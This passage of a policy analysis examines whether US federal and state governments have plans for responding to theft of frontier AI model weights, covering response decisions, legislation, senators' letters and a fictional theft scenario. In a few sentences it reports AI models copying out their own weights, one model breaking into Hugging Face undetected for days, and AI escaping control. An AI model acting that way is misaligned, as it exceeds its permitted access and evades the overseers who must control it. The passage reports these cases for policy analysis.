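Internal government records could provide evidence without an experiment. A memo recommending that an agency drop a test because the labs are secure would be direct evidence of compensation. Researchers could also track officials' views when an independent assessor first certifies a lab as secure against state attacks. If support for testing then fell most among officials who had read the assessment, while their general worry about AI stayed the same, trust in security would be a likely cause.

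## Whether governments have planned for stolen weights

Officials who are falsely confident in lab security have little reason to decide in advance what they would do after a theft, so a lack of planning is one expected sign of false confidence. No government appears to have published a plan for stolen weights. American laws, orders and guidance cover parts of the problem, but they deal far more with preventing a theft than with responding to one.

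### Eight decisions

A complete plan would settle eight matters, roughly in this order:

1. Who detects the theft and confirms it. The first sign could come from the developer, from a cloud provider, or from an intelligence agency that finds the model in foreign hands.
2. Whom the developer has to tell, and how fast.
3. How to assess the loss. Investigators need to find out which model the thief copied and whether source code or research methods went with it.
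4. How to revise the estimate of the lead.
5. Which defences to hurry. The thief may return for the next model, and other developers may have the same weakness.
6. How to limit the thief's access to chips.
7. What to say to the rival. A public accusation may reveal how investigators discovered the theft, but silence may look like acceptance.
8. Whether to speed up or slow down development at home.

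The later decisions depend on the earlier ones. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and China has enough chips to use whatever it steals. Stealing the newest American model would erase the whole lead, while stealing a four-month-old model would erase only two months of it. If investigators see a 60 per cent chance that the newest model was stolen and a 40 per cent chance that nothing was, the expected remaining lead is 2.4 months (0.4 × 6). A government that skipped the assessment might react to a two-month loss as if it had lost the whole lead.

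### A theft scenario from 2024

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *AI Emergency Preparedness*, examined how well the federal government could handle three AI emergencies, including the theft of a powerful model by a foreign state. In that scenario, an American developer has a model that speeds up AI research about tenfold, and wants to stop further development for at least a few months because its safeguards aren't ready. The company has invested heavily in security, including a programme against insider threats, but not enough to stop a state. American intelligence agencies pick up signs that foreign governments know about the model and may be planning to steal it. One government then steals it, probably with an insider's help, and uses it to build stronger models. That government either loses control of these models or uses them to attack other countries.

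The developer in this scenario has paused development to use its lead for caution, but the theft removes that lead. Wasil and colleagues don't discuss whether the developer should then resume. Resuming might restore the lead, but two projects would then be running without adequate safeguards instead of one. Officials would find this hard to decide during a crisis.

The paper lists steps for the first 48 hours of a different emergency, in which AI research accelerates out of control: halt development, secure the weights and bring together AI and national security experts. Its advice on theft concentrates on prevention, because the government would have "few options" once a foreign state had a copy of the weights. It suggests locking down the data centre, disrupting the attacker's operations in advance and moving the most dangerous research to a secure national laboratory. The United States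 could also announce beforehand that it would treat an attempted theft as a threat to national security.

The paper is right that nobody can take back a copied file, but it is too pessimistic about the other ways to respond to a theft. A government could still restrict the thief's supply of chips, protect the next model and stop relying on a lead it no longer has.

The paper also found more general gaps. A junior official who received a worrying report might not know whom to pass it to, and a senior official might not see why it mattered. Wasil and colleagues recommended a hotline with staff who understand AI, regular interviews with developers' employees, government auditors inside the companies, and an office for AI emergencies. They also wanted regular drills and written plans that specify what would put them into effect. The idea of auditors has since been included in the SAFE AI Act,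 a bill in Congress that is not yet law.

### Federal measures since 2024

The government has lost one source of information that the paper assumed it would have. An executive order by President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government how they protected their work and who held the weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His June 2026 memorandum on AI and national security also rescinded the Biden administration's framework for that field, according to The Next Web.

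Congress has come closer to requiring a plan. In June 2025 Representative Darin LaHood introduced a bill that would have required the NSA to write an "AI Security Playbook" on how to detect, stop and respond to attempts to steal advanced AI. The playbook would also have included a hypothetical plan for highly secure AI systems run by the government, according to congress.wiki (2025).

A provision on the same subject became law that December in the annual defence act. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (AGORA, 2025) requires the NSA's director to develop guidance on defending AI from theft by hostile states. The guidance must identify what would help an adversary most, and strategies to "identify, protect, detect, respond, and recover". But the section doesn't mention a plan for government-run AI or set a deadline, and it allows the NSA to keep the guidance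 classified.

The words "respond" and "recover" are the closest that any of these federal measures comes to requiring a plan for a successful theft. But they are standard headings in cybersecurity advice and usually refer to what an organisation does about a break-in. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the NSA and its allies similarly tell organisations, in public guidance, to keep an incident response plan for their AI supply chains. A company can recover from many attacks by restoring its systems, but that does nothing about a model China already has. The defence act also doesn't require the NSA to say how a theft should change the estimate of the lead, or what to say to Beijing.

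It's also unclear whether the NSA would be in charge after a theft. NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* describes the remit of the agency's AI security centre as national security systems and the defence industry. That might include a developer with military contracts, but it doesn't make the centre responsible for commercial models in general.

The order in Trump's June memorandum to protect frontier models also covers the data centres that run them, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). CADE's *White House directs faster AI adoption across US national security agencies* reports deadlines only for other tasks. Agencies had 90 days to update rules on autonomous weapons and AI governance, and 120 days to make it easier to buy new models. An executive order three days earlier set a 30-day deadline for cyber defence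 work, but only on the government's own national security systems, according to the White House text.

No federal exercise on stolen model weights appears to be public, but members of Congress have rehearsed a related emergency. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes in *Red Kraken* an exercise it ran in July 2026 with members of two House committees. A bipartisan group played the American government against an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. The scenario began with a crisis over Taiwan in 2027 and Chinese preparations to attack American transport networks.

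### What state laws require developers to report

California, New York and Illinois all require developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident", but they count the theft of weights as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

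| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Duty to report theft that injures nobody | No | No | No |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred |

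If a Chinese agency quietly copied a model and used it for research, probably nobody would be injured, so the developer would not have to report the theft under any of these laws. Each law sets a shorter, 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but only if they already meet the definition. Developers can still report a theft voluntarily, and some may have other duties, for example under defence contracts.

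New York at first went further. The version of its law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to report the theft of weights within 72 hours, according to the National Law Review. A theft qualified if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt yet. An earlier New York State Senate text defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. But Hochul had negotiated an amendment with lawmakers that replaced New York's definition of a reportable incident with California's, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

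Illinois uses the same wording, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the state's law as largely modelled on the other two. The three laws reflect one drafting choice that two states copied, so they shouldn't count as three separate judgements that theft is unimportant. State legislators may also have left foreign espionage to the federal government. If so, reports might not reach the people who need them, because all three laws allow state officials to share them with federal agencies but don't require it.

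### Two senators ask about notification

In their April 2026 letter to nine AI companies, Sen. Jim Banks and Sen. Chuck Grassley asked about a much wider range of thefts than the state laws cover. They asked for each company's policy on notifying the federal government if it detected or suspected that someone linked to a foreign country had accessed or copied its weights. Any company without such a policy was to say so and explain why. The senators asked the same about a model that tried to copy out weights itself. They requested answers by 26 May, but the companies don't appear to have published any.

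On 14 May Banks put a similar question to the administration in a letter that he alone signed. He asked which incidents companies should have to report to the federal government immediately, and how they should notify it if China stole the weights of an advanced model. Because the existing arrangements were voluntary, he also asked what policies the government would need if a company withheld information for financial or political reasons. The letter went to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Secretary of State Marco Rubio, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. Banks requested a staff briefing within 60 days.

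The letter suggests that Senator Banks, who follows the subject closely, didn't know of a settled procedure for reporting a theft. But senators also ask questions to get an answer on the record, or to press for a policy they already want. Banks saw preparing for a theft as part of trying to win the race with China. In the same letter, he said that the United States had to build AI that outperforms people at AI research before China did, and he rejected arms-control agreements.

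Sen. Jim Banks wrote to Bessent again in August and asked what scenarios the country should prepare for if models escaped their developers' control. He also asked how well companies could prevent theft, but not what the government would do if it happened.

The August letter also warns about relying on developers to detect a theft. OpenAI took several days to realise that its own model had broken into Hugging Face, even after Hugging Face had noticed the intrusion. Tracing a model's actions is different from catching a spy, but a foreign intelligence service would try much harder to hide.

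### The theft of Agent-2, a fictional example

The fictional forecast *AI 2027* describes in detail the theft of the AI model Agent-2 and the American response. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal the model from OpenBrain, an invented American developer with SL3 security. They use an insider's credentials to extract the keys that protect the encrypted weights, then copy the model in pieces from about 25 servers. The whole operation takes less than two hours.

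| Decision | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Detecting and confirming the theft | An AI that monitors network traffic notices an unusual transfer, and the signs of a state operation are unmistakable |
| Telling the government | Company leaders inform the White House |
| Hurrying defences | Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team |
| Limiting access to chips | The government tightens export controls six months later |
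| Sending a message to China | The president orders cyberattacks on a Chinese developer, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan |
| Setting the pace at home | OpenBrain keeps going and has a stronger model the next month |

The story says little about how officials assess the loss or revise their estimate of the lead. The White House draws up contingency plans only in August. Under these plans, if the lead is in danger, the government could take data centres from weaker American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising its share of the world's computing power from 20 to 50 per cent. The Pentagon also prepares a plan for physical attacks on Chinese data centres, and a smaller group works on what to do if an AI escapes control.

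By May, the president and his advisers are "satisfied that model weights are well-secured for now", although a spy is still passing research methods to Beijing. Their confidence may be justified, because they have improved security since the theft and China hasn't stolen a newer model's weights by August. They also keep working on security.

The story is fiction, so it can't show how real officials would behave. Its officials also have an easier job than real ones might, because they learn of the theft almost at once and know who did it. A real plan would also have to cover thefts that officials only suspect or that happened long ago. Even prompt notification might not stop the copying. A developer that took the full 72 hours New York allows for reporting would disclose a two-hour theft almost three days after it ended.

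### Other reasons for not having a plan

American measures cover some of the eight decisions, mainly those about detection and defence. Public documents contain almost nothing on the decisions that matter most for race policy: how to revise estimates of the lead after a theft, what to tell a rival, and whether to change the pace of development. False confidence could explain this gap, but so could several other causes.

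Governments often prepare badly even for disasters they expect, such as hurricanes. Wasil and colleagues cite a 2023 review in which FEMA, the federal emergency agency, found significant gaps in national planning, training, exercises and coordination. The review didn't cover AI risks, which suggests they were a low priority.

Staff shortages and unclear authority could also prevent planning. CAISI, for example, had no permanent leader in August. The NSA writes security guidance, the Commerce Department controls chip exports, and reports required by state laws go to emergency agencies or a financial regulator. An official who fully expects a theft could therefore still assume that planning for it is someone else's job.

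Officials may also be reluctant to admit weakness, since a published plan would show voters, investors and China that the government expects a theft. That would be a reason to keep a plan secret rather than to have none. The United States may well have a classified plan, especially for retaliation or messages to China, because publishing those parts would give China time to prepare.

The lack of a public plan is therefore weak evidence of what officials believe. Suppose the chance of having no public plan is 95 per cent if officials trust the labs and 80 per cent if they don't. An observer who initially saw a 50 per cent chance that officials trust the labs should raise it only to 54 per cent.

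Some officials may not plan for stolen weights because they think they could do nothing useful after a theft. They would then put all their effort into prevention, as *AI Emergency Preparedness* largely recommends for this scenario. To outsiders, they would look much like officials who trust the labs, since neither group would have a plan for the aftermath. But the June memorandum orders agencies to protect the weights, which officials would have less reason to do if they were sure the weights were already safe. The emphasis on prevention therefore fits doubt about current security somewhat better than trust in it. Officials could still become overconfident later if they assume that the new protections have worked.

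As with other safeguards, internal records could help separate these explanations. Refusing to hold a drill for stolen weights would point to false confidence if officials refused because they believed the labs were secure, but not if they refused because of cost or because another agency was responsible.
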